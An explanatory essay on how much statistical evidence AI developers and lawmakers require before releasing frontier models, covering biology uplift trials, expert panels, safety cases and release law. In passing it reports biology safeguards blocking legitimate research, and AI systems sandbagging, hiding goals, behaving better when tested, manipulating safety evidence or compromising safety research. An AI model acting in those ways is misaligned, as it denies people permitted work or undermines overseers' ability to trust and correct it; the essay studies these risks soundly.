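Bad advice was part of what held participants back, and better models can correct it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. Participants had to make a plan before starting the laboratory work, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt.

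Twelve of the 56 people with models completed the task, or 21 percent. Those twelve were 41 percent of the 29 who made a good plan, so beginners' practical skills may have been less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested. The other 27 might have succeeded less often than that even with a good plan, because people who made one were probably also more capable in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that trials of more advanced models could find more uplift. The forecasters expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. The forecasters had overestimated the effect of the 2025 models, but Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved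 on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

Developers have run smaller uplift trials on later models, but a written plan or correct answers don't show what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Until someone repeats the laboratory trial, a developer that uses the 2025 results to justify releasing a newer model has to assume that it helps beginners no more than the old ones did, and the corrected mistakes are a good reason to doubt that.

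## What developers and laws require before release

Developers seldom name a standard of proof when they announce a release, but they usually explain what they could and couldn't establish. Readers can infer from this which claim the developers presumed to be true.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. They included automated filters (classifiers) that block help with weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but "could not rule out the need".

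Anthropic had designed the safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required the safeguards for any model that crossed this threshold and any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. This is a reversed null hypothesis, with "sufficiently far" as an unquantified margin.

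The company's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had passed this test. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic also said that evaluations take longer as models approach the threshold. It therefore released Opus 4 with the safeguards while it continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model proved not to need them.

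Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither company said how likely it thought the danger was. A developer can lack definitive evidence whether the probability of danger is 2 percent or 80 percent. But a low standard is easy to defend here because the developer only has to add safeguards. With a loss ratio of 10, a developer should hold a model back if the probability of danger is above about 9 percent. If needless safeguards do a tenth as much harm as needlessly holding the model back, and the safeguards work, the developer should add them above about 1 percent.

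Safeguards can still block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent two months later to reduce false positives. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help either researchers or attackers. The false positives hindered biologists for those two months, but the company could correct them quickly because it hosted the model.

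### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic applied different standards to different dangers when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

Anthropic kept the cautious default for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this ability, and it did the same with the more capable Mythos 5.1. The model passed several of the company's benchmarks. For example, it scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross the threshold, but under the cautious default that possibility is enough to require safeguards.

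The threshold for novel weapons is higher. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic "determined" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

The automated tests didn't settle this. In one, the model had to design and assess RNA sequences with little information about their function, and it outperformed at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who took the same test. In another, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and did better than a specialised protein model. Anthropic considers these abilities necessary but not sufficient for designing novel weapons. It based its decision largely on weaknesses that experts noticed. The model rarely produced original ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and sometimes misreported published research findings.

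Anthropic admitted that the experts had used a version without safeguards, in which these weaknesses may be more pronounced, and that this "modestly" reduced its confidence. A company that wanted proof of safety at the 95 percent bar would have struggled to release the model on this evidence. The decision is closer to the balance of probability, because Anthropic weighed all the evidence and accepted the conclusion that seemed more likely. However, it also gave the model broader biology safeguards than its weaker models had, so it didn't rely entirely on that conclusion being right.

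Anthropic applied a more lenient default to a third danger, harmful manipulation. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for this danger. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. These are equally good reasons to doubt that the model crossed the threshold and to doubt that it stayed below. Under the default Anthropic used for known weapons, an inconclusive result would have counted as crossing.

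Outside reviewers examined the public evidence on novel weapons and agreed that the model was unlikely to cross that threshold. But they thought the decision depended too much on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the RNA test by giving it too few resources. Outside organisations had tested other risks, such as the automation of AI research, but the reviewers found no sign that any had independently assessed the chemical and biological risks. They wanted Anthropic to let an independent assessor see the unpublished data and publish its own conclusions.

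### How much a small panel can show

None of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 the top score of 4, which would mean that it offered insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. If they are a random sample of qualified chemists, the calculation for tests with no observed failures shows how little this rules out:

| Panel, none of whom gives the top score | 95 percent upper bound on the share of all such experts who would |
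| --- | --- |
| 3 experts | 63% |
| 8 experts | 31% |
| 12 experts | 22% |
| 30 experts | 9.5% |

Scores from three chemists are therefore too few to rule out that most qualified chemists would give the top score. The three also disagreed widely, which is another reason for caution.

Anthropic had stated a rule for such panels in April 2026, when it published its evaluation of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It would treat it as a meaningful sign that the model might help with novel weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. More than a dozen experts took part, and none gave it a 4.

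The default under this rule is that the model is below the threshold. On a panel of 12, four experts would have to give the top score. Even if 40 percent of all qualified experts would give that score, a panel of 12 would include fewer than four of them about 23 percent of the time. One strength of the rule is that Anthropic stated what result would have counted as a warning. But the two experts who tested the model on chemical weapons could not have met the minimum by themselves, even if both had given the top score.

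Anthropic also ran two uplift trials with Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these critical failures.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four. Even with the widest spread of scores consistent with these figures, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the average is about 3, well above the benchmark of 1.8. Twelve people were enough because the result was so far from the benchmark. The benchmark was also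 fairly cautious, since a group could have met it even if most of its protocols would have failed.

But the people with Mythos Preview also wrote "significantly better protocols" than a control group of six who had only the internet. If Anthropic meant "significantly" in the statistical sense, the trial rejected the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference, and a developer that held back every model with significant uplift would have held this one back. Anthropic instead asked whether the help had reached a level it considered worrying. That question is more relevant, as long as the company chose the level well.

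The other trial was less informative. Ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it credible and substantially improved by the model. No plan met both criteria. This is a sensitive benchmark, but with only ten people, the upper bound on the share who could succeed is 26 percent. The trial also had no control group working without the model.

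In the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists did slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

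In this exercise, "no clear difference" between specialist and generalist teams is the alarming result, because it suggests that the model can replace specialists. But five teams are too few to show that. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten by luck. No ranking of the five teams could therefore have been significant at the 5 percent level, so the exercise could not have shown whether the model closes the gap between generalists and specialists.

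### Thresholds that change or go unstated

A developer can also make it easier to clear a model for release by changing the threshold. In April, Anthropic defined the threshold for novel weapons as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It admitted that, on a very literal reading, many models already met this threshold by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording.

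In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold among its policy changes. The updated threshold, in use by September, was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts.

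Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible, because a threshold that every useful research assistant crosses doesn't distinguish the most dangerous models. The company had also announced the planned change before it published the June findings. But a model that can "significantly uplift" such groups sounds much closer to the April threshold than to the September one. Readers who see only that each model "does not cross" could easily miss the difference between the two thresholds.

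A test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders raises the same problem. In April, Anthropic described high concern as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen, but in September the description was meeting every criterion on every method for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of the ten, which doesn't meet the September definition but might have met the April one if it did so on every method. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that high scores mean the DNA would work. That is a good reason to give the result little weight, but a reader still can't tell whether Anthropic changed its benchmark or just described it differently.

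Anthropic released the next versions on November 9, again offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes the main results of Anthropic's latest team exercise. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 without using it, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with another Claude model, Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

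If a working day is eight hours, the model had done about 120 hours of work in 16. Mowshowitz agreed that this upgrade probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have. He also doubted that the method would detect a dangerous jump before it happened. Both complaints are fair. If a company doesn't say beforehand what result would change its decision, it can describe every new model as a modest improvement on the last.

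A numerical threshold makes disagreements easier to see. In September, Anthropic said that AI was not yet automating its research to a dangerous degree, partly because it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with the decision not to apply this threshold to Mythos 5.2, reports that just before the November release METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. On the balance of probability, an estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2. But a company required to show that the speed-up was below 2 would fail if it could plausibly be 3. METR may have been measuring something slightly different, since Anthropic doesn't count a doubling of each researcher's output as a doubling of overall progress.

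### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument and so bears the burden of proof, as with a reversed null hypothesis. A safety case can also include evidence that doesn't come from a statistical test, such as how well the safeguards work or how closely staff monitor the model.

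OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach in the version that took effect in February, which the company has since amended. For models that can help people make known weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because by then AI systems might be doing much of the safety analysis and could manipulate the evidence.

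"Strong" could mean 80 percent or 99.9 percent confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate, and wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid "a race to the bottom".

These are also recommendations for the whole industry, not promises. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now says it can't follow all of its recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In the loss ratio, this argument raises the loss from a false alarm and lowers the loss from false reassurance, because an attacker could use someone else's model. This may be true of a single company, but every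 company can make the same argument, and if they all do, they will all release models that none would have released alone.

The August *Risk Report* is an example of a safety case for a leading model. Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four narrower claims that such goals are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training methods used, and tests of the models themselves. It argues separately that if a model did have such goals, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

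Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model has hidden goals, and each of four lines of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of three. Together they cut the odds 81-fold, to a probability of about 1 percent. But if all four would fail for the same reason, they count as only one, and the probability is still 25 percent. They could all fail, for example, because models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of the argument, that this may be more widespread than it believes. An outside reviewer should therefore check both how convincing each claim is and how much the claims depend on one another.

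### Who has to prove what in law

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring proof of safety, because signatories must find a model's systemic risks acceptable before they release it. They must define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that don't bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around.

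The code also calls for rigorous evaluations, and mentions sample size, statistical significance and statistical power as signs of rigour. But it sets no significance level, minimum power or margin. A signatory could choose a 95 percent test for danger with 50 participants or a 95 percent test for safety with 500, if it could justify the choice to the European Commission.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk without proving that the model is dangerous. The Commission's own evaluation only has to raise "serious and substantiated concern". This standard resembles the English courts' test for predicting harm to a child, which requires a real possibility based on facts. It is lower than "more likely than not" but higher than mere suspicion.

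California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets no standard of proof for release. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new leading model, a summary of those assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" defines which risks a developer must consider, not how certain it must be that they are small.

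The state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state therefore has to prove that a developer misled people or broke its own rules, and nobody has to prove that a model is safe. If a framework allowed the release of any model that showed no significant evidence of danger, the developer could comply while running trials too small to find such evidence.

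An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought it wasn't based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their abilities.

According to The Next Web (October 2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

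Courts should be involved because an order to stop a release can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials might otherwise use the power to punish a company they disliked. But to prove that a catastrophe is "imminent", the government would need evidence that nobody is likely to have before release. In the invented trial, there was about a 26 percent chance that the model added more danger than the developer could tolerate. Even at 95 percent, the government would still have had to show that someone was about to use the model for an attack. It would also have to depend on the developer's tests, because the developer would hold most of the relevant evidence.

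Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader powers a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. The first three would help with the problem of who holds the evidence. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period is simple to enforce because nobody has to prove anything, but it delays safe and dangerous models equally. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

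### How much evidence should lawmakers need?

Lawmakers face the same choice of default as developers. They can wait for evidence of harm before they regulate, or they can regulate while the evidence is incomplete.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. AI companies decide what to study and disclose. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than diffuse or slow ones, and nobody can have direct evidence of a disaster that has never happened. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the evidence was not yet good enough.

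They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register models, document how they assess risks, report incidents and give outside researchers access. A government that imposes no such rules is partly responsible for the lack of evidence it complains about.

Other researchers worry more about rules based on speculation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has called for policy based on "science, not science fiction". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no sound basis. Forecasters have no similar past events to count, no established theory to calculate from, and no good record of getting such questions right. If governments restricted AI because of such estimates, they could give up large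 benefits, and restrictions on who may build or publish models could concentrate power in a few companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a strong argument against treating a guess as a measurement. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the 2025 laboratory trial, even though they could reason from similar tasks. But uncertainty about the probability of a disaster doesn't make that probability low. The objection also applies much less to whether a particular model helps people with a particular dangerous task, because researchers can test that.

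The two sides disagree less about rules that produce evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Li and colleagues also want governments to speed up the collection of evidence, and they recommend agreeing in advance which findings should lead to which policies. That would address Casper and colleagues' concern about endless demands for more proof, because a company couldn't raise the standard after the results came in.

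The evidence needed to justify a law should therefore depend on what the law requires. Requiring developers to report the size and statistical power of their trials places little burden on them, and lawmakers can repeal the requirement if it proves useless, so they don't need to show first that any model is dangerous. Banning a type of model should require much stronger evidence, because a ban could be a far greater burden and harder to reverse.

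## What an evaluation report should state

A developer that writes only "the difference was not significant at the 95 percent level" has applied its own standard and left readers no way to apply a different one. To do that, they need more figures:

| Standard | What a reader needs to apply it |
| --- | --- |
| 95 percent bar, null hypothesis of no added danger | The counts in each group, the number of outcomes tested, and the chance of missing a rise as large as the margin |
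| 95 percent bar, reversed null hypothesis | The counts, the margin, and the date the developer set it |
| Balance of probability | The counts, and the probability of danger under more than one prior |
| Limit based on the loss ratio | The same probabilities, and the loss ratio the developer used |

The counts matter most, because a reader can calculate almost everything else from them. The exceptions are the margin, its date, the number of outcomes and the loss ratio, which only the developer can supply.

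### "No significant uplift was found"

A developer could truthfully write this about the invented trial. A more useful version would be:

> Ten of 50 people (20 percent) completed the task without the model and 15 of 50 (30 percent) with it, a rise of 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −7 to 27). On 3 March, before the trial, we set 15 points as the smallest rise that would change our decision. We could not reject the hypothesis that the model makes no difference (one-sided p = 0.12), but a trial of this size would miss a true 15-point rise about 49 percent of the time. Nor could we reject the hypothesis that the rise is 15 points or more (p = 0.28). We tested no other outcomes. The probability that the rise exceeds 15 points is about 26 percent with flat priors, 8 percent if we start out expecting no rise, and 33 percent if we start out expecting a 15-point rise.

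The original sentence doesn't name the null hypothesis, so readers may assume that the developer tried to show safety and succeeded. The new version reports both tests, neither of which settles the question. The date lets readers check that the developer didn't choose the margin to fit the result. The developer should calculate the chance of missing a rise as large as the margin, because power calculated from the observed rise only restates the p-value.

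If the developer had tested ten outcomes, it should report each p-value with and without a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction would raise the 0.12 to 1, the highest possible value, even though the same people would have succeeded. Readers who saw only the corrected figure might think there was no sign of uplift.

The last two probabilities come from bell-shaped priors with a standard deviation of 10 points. They show how much the answer depends on what someone believed beforehand. A reader who thinks false reassurance is five times as bad as a false alarm can accept a probability of up to about 17 percent, so they would release the model only under the optimistic prior. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the two priors would give about 5 and 14 percent, and this reader could release the model under either.

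### "The model produced no harmful outputs"

For the earlier example of 520 prompts built from 26 requests, the developer could write:

> The model gave one reply to each of 520 prompts, and none was harmful. The prompts were 26 requests, each worded 20 ways, and two people read every reply. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful replies to prompts like these is 0.57 percent if the prompts are independent, and about 1.1 percent if replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.1. A version of the model without safeguards gave 410 harmful replies to the same prompts. We did not test long conversations.

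The new version gives the denominator and the unit of analysis, which here is the prompt, and identifies who judged the replies. Kaur points out that a rate of harm depends on the model, on how testers tried to provoke harm, and on what they counted as harmful, so a stricter judge can find a higher rate in the same model. The version of the model without safeguards serves as a positive control.

The report includes the bound because readers want to know about more than these 520 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication that tests its methods on 22 language models, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly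 on the benchmark but not on the wider range, because the second estimate must also account for which questions the benchmark happened to include. A developer that reports zero failures on the benchmark and calls the model safe is extending that result to the wider range.

Anthropic used similar wording in its system card for Mythos 5.1, writing that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or of overtly malicious actions. That statement should come with the number of replies monitored. Even if the monitoring caught every instance and the replies were independent, finding none in 10,000 replies would put the upper bound on the rate at 0.03 percent, while finding none in ten million would put it at 0.00003 percent.

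### "We determined that the model does not cross the threshold"

Decisions about thresholds often combine several kinds of evidence, so no single p-value can replace this sentence. But a developer can still explain how it reached its decision. For an invented panel of 12 experts, it could write:

> On 3 March, before testing, we defined the threshold as the ability to replace a scarce expert, the same definition we used for our last model. We presumed that the model was below the threshold, and would have treated top scores from at least four of 12 experts as a warning. None gave one, so the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such experts who would give a top score is 22 percent. If the true share were 40 percent, we would get no warning 23 percent of the time. Taking all our tests together, we put the probability that the model crosses the threshold at 10 percent. Two outside reviewers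 put it at 5 and 30 percent. We consider false reassurance four times as bad as a false alarm, so we accept a probability of up to 20 percent, and we have decided to release the model.

The word "determined" makes a decision sound like a measurement. The new version states the default and separates the decision from the measurement, so a reader can accept the evidence and still reject the loss ratio, or agree with the second reviewer that the model is too dangerous to release.

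If the developer has changed its definition of the threshold, it should report the result under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can tell whether a model passed because it was safer than expected or because the threshold had moved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a similar rule for researchers who change their main outcome after seeing the data.

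### What published reports leave out

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including the reports on GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4. The disclosures gave both the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate for only one endpoint. None gave the information about related prompts that a reader needs to interpret such a rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary. The newest disclosure is from May 2025, so current reports may be better.

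Exact counts can help readers work out how uncertain a result is. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful reply from Claude 2, and from those counts Kaur could calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that do so.

When counts are missing, outsiders have to reconstruct them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety evaluations of language models are unreliable, re-examined a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues about OpenAI's o1 model. Guan and colleagues had reported that o1 was better than competing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. To check this against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels on a chart:

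| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| Harmful prompts refused, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmful prompts refused, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automated judge underestimated Claude's refusal rate by about 11 points and o1's by only 4.5, so a highly significant result mostly disappeared once people checked the replies. A confidence interval based on the automated scores would not have revealed this, because it accounts for chance variation but not for a judge that is harsher on one model than the other. A report should therefore state how often people disagreed with the automated judge on each model.

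Beyer and colleagues don't dispute the original paper's conclusions, because that paper also used larger internal datasets. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in Claude's favour to 9 in o1's, so the p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the models are equally good at answering harmless prompts. Both models answered the same 250 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might have given a clearer answer, but that requires the result for each prompt, not just the totals.

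A report can also include figures but make them easy to miss. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depend on internal testing software and large computing budgets. It also found worsening safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

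CAISS found similar problems at the other companies and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did on some points. CAISS's own summary is also incomplete, because it gives the sevenfold increase without the two rates, which could be 0.1 and 0.7 percent or 10 and 70 percent.

### Reporting templates and plans made in advance

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for developers to fill in once for each kind of harm. It includes the counts, the unit of analysis, the correlation between prompts, an upper bound, the smallest effect the developer wanted to detect, and the prior odds and loss ratio behind its decision. One field is for the strongest claim the result supports. Suppose a developer tests 520 independent prompts and gets no harmful replies. If a dangerous model would give harmful replies to 1 percent of prompts, the developer may claim that the result cuts the odds that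 the model is dangerous by a factor of ten. If a dangerous model would do so for 0.01 percent of prompts, the developer may claim only an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful replies.

Developers already hold the counts the template requires but not all of the other data, although Kaur argues that they hold all of it. The template also has fields for how often the test finds harm in a model known to be dangerous and how often it finds harm in an acceptable one. Kaur admits that the second is hard to estimate. A developer should be allowed to write "not measured" in such fields, since a guess could be more misleading than a blank.

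*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which covers trials with human participants, recommends that researchers register their plan publicly before they start, keep a dated history of changes, and report any departure from the plan. They should set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, and afterwards report exact p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals. The paper's labels for the strength of the evidence range from "suggestive" through "strong" to "very strong".

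The guidelines also set four levels of transparency: researchers disclose what they did, they share their data and code, an independent party checks the data and code, and others repeat the analysis or the experiment. The guidelines cite research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 percent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34 percent closely matched its numerical estimate. A developer whose estimate is just below its margin should therefore publish enough for others to reanalyse the data.

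Both proposals favour registering plans in advance, but differ on what the plan must settle. Kaur wants it to include the criteria for the release decision, and the template calls for the loss ratio behind them. The trial guidelines call for a threshold of practical importance and a discussion of costs and benefits, but not a loss ratio or a prior. They also grade evidence that an effect exists, whereas Kaur measures how far a clean result should reduce someone's belief that a model is dangerous. If a report of the invented trial described the evidence of uplift as "less than suggestive", readers could therefore make the same mistake as with "not significant".

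Kaur's plan is better for a release decision, because a developer that registers only its outcome and sample size can still decide afterwards what result is acceptable. The trial guidelines are better on departures from the plan, which Kaur's template has no field for. A developer could combine the two, and should also state in advance how it will treat an unusable test. If Anthropic had registered such a rule, readers would know whether it had decided before testing that an "inconclusive" result on influence campaigns would allow the release to go ahead.

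### Time, secrecy and false precision

Developers may have only days or weeks between the end of training and release, which makes larger trials difficult, but reporting the counts from a finished test takes very little time. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates the uncertainty from a spreadsheet of test results with four lines of code. It can also correct an automated judge's scores using a sample that people have labelled, although such corrections work poorly when the sample is very small. Choosing a margin takes longer, but a developer can choose one before training ends and reuse it for later models.

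A more serious objection is that details about dangerous capabilities could help attackers. However, readers can calculate an interval from a result such as "15 of 50" without seeing the prompts or laboratory protocols, and that result doesn't show anyone how to make a weapon. Other results are more sensitive. For example, a table showing which step of a process the model helps with most could help an attacker decide where to use the model.

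In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, members of an international network of government AI evaluators recommend confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. They would decide what to disclose by audience, withholding dangerous test questions and methods of getting around safeguards from the public but sharing some of this material with trusted institutions and the model's developer. The public could still learn how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, and see harmless examples from it.

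*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It proposes three tiers for NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in which the permitted strength of a safety claim depends on who can see the evidence. Authors would publish the evidence if that was safe. Otherwise they would show it to a confidential panel, and could then make a strong but qualified claim. Authors who couldn't show it even to the panel could mention the result as context, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

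This is a good rule, because it stops a developer from gaining by secrecy. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, readers have only the company's word that it supports the claim. But the proposal covers conference papers, and developers publish most safety claims in system cards, which conferences don't review. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few reviewers are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies they would assess. A regulator could apply the same rule to system cards.

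The third objection is that more numbers can make weak evidence look precise. "26 percent" sounds like a measurement, but it depends on a prior and on whether the volunteers resemble real attackers. Developers can reduce this risk by rounding their figures, giving results for several priors, and stating what the interval leaves out. Omitting the numbers would not help, because for the same evidence, "does not cross the threshold" sounds more certain than "10 percent, with outside estimates from 5 to 30".

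A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference between their scores, because overlap between their separate intervals can mislead. ISED gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100, with an interval from 74 to 89, and rightly warns against concluding that a model scoring 87 is better. But if the second model scored 93, its interval would run from about 86 to 97 and would still overlap with the first, even though the difference would have a p-value of about 0.03.

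### Who reports and who decides

Official guidance so far mostly covers how to produce evidence. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for running, analysing and reporting benchmark tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its draft guidance on evaluating uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The international network's best-practice document for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

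Evaluators should report the counts, intervals and probabilities, and disclose who paid them. They should not declare a model safe enough, because that depends on how much danger the public should accept. This fits Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them. Ideally, evaluators would work for an independent organisation. If they work for the developer, someone outside it should be able to check their data.

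The people responsible for the release should set the margin and the loss ratio before the evaluators begin, because the evaluators need the margin to work out how many participants to recruit. At present, the developer's executives are usually responsible for the release. For dangers that fall mainly on the public, a regulator should set both figures. Until a regulator has that power, the executives should publish their figures and sign the decision themselves, separately from the evaluators' report.

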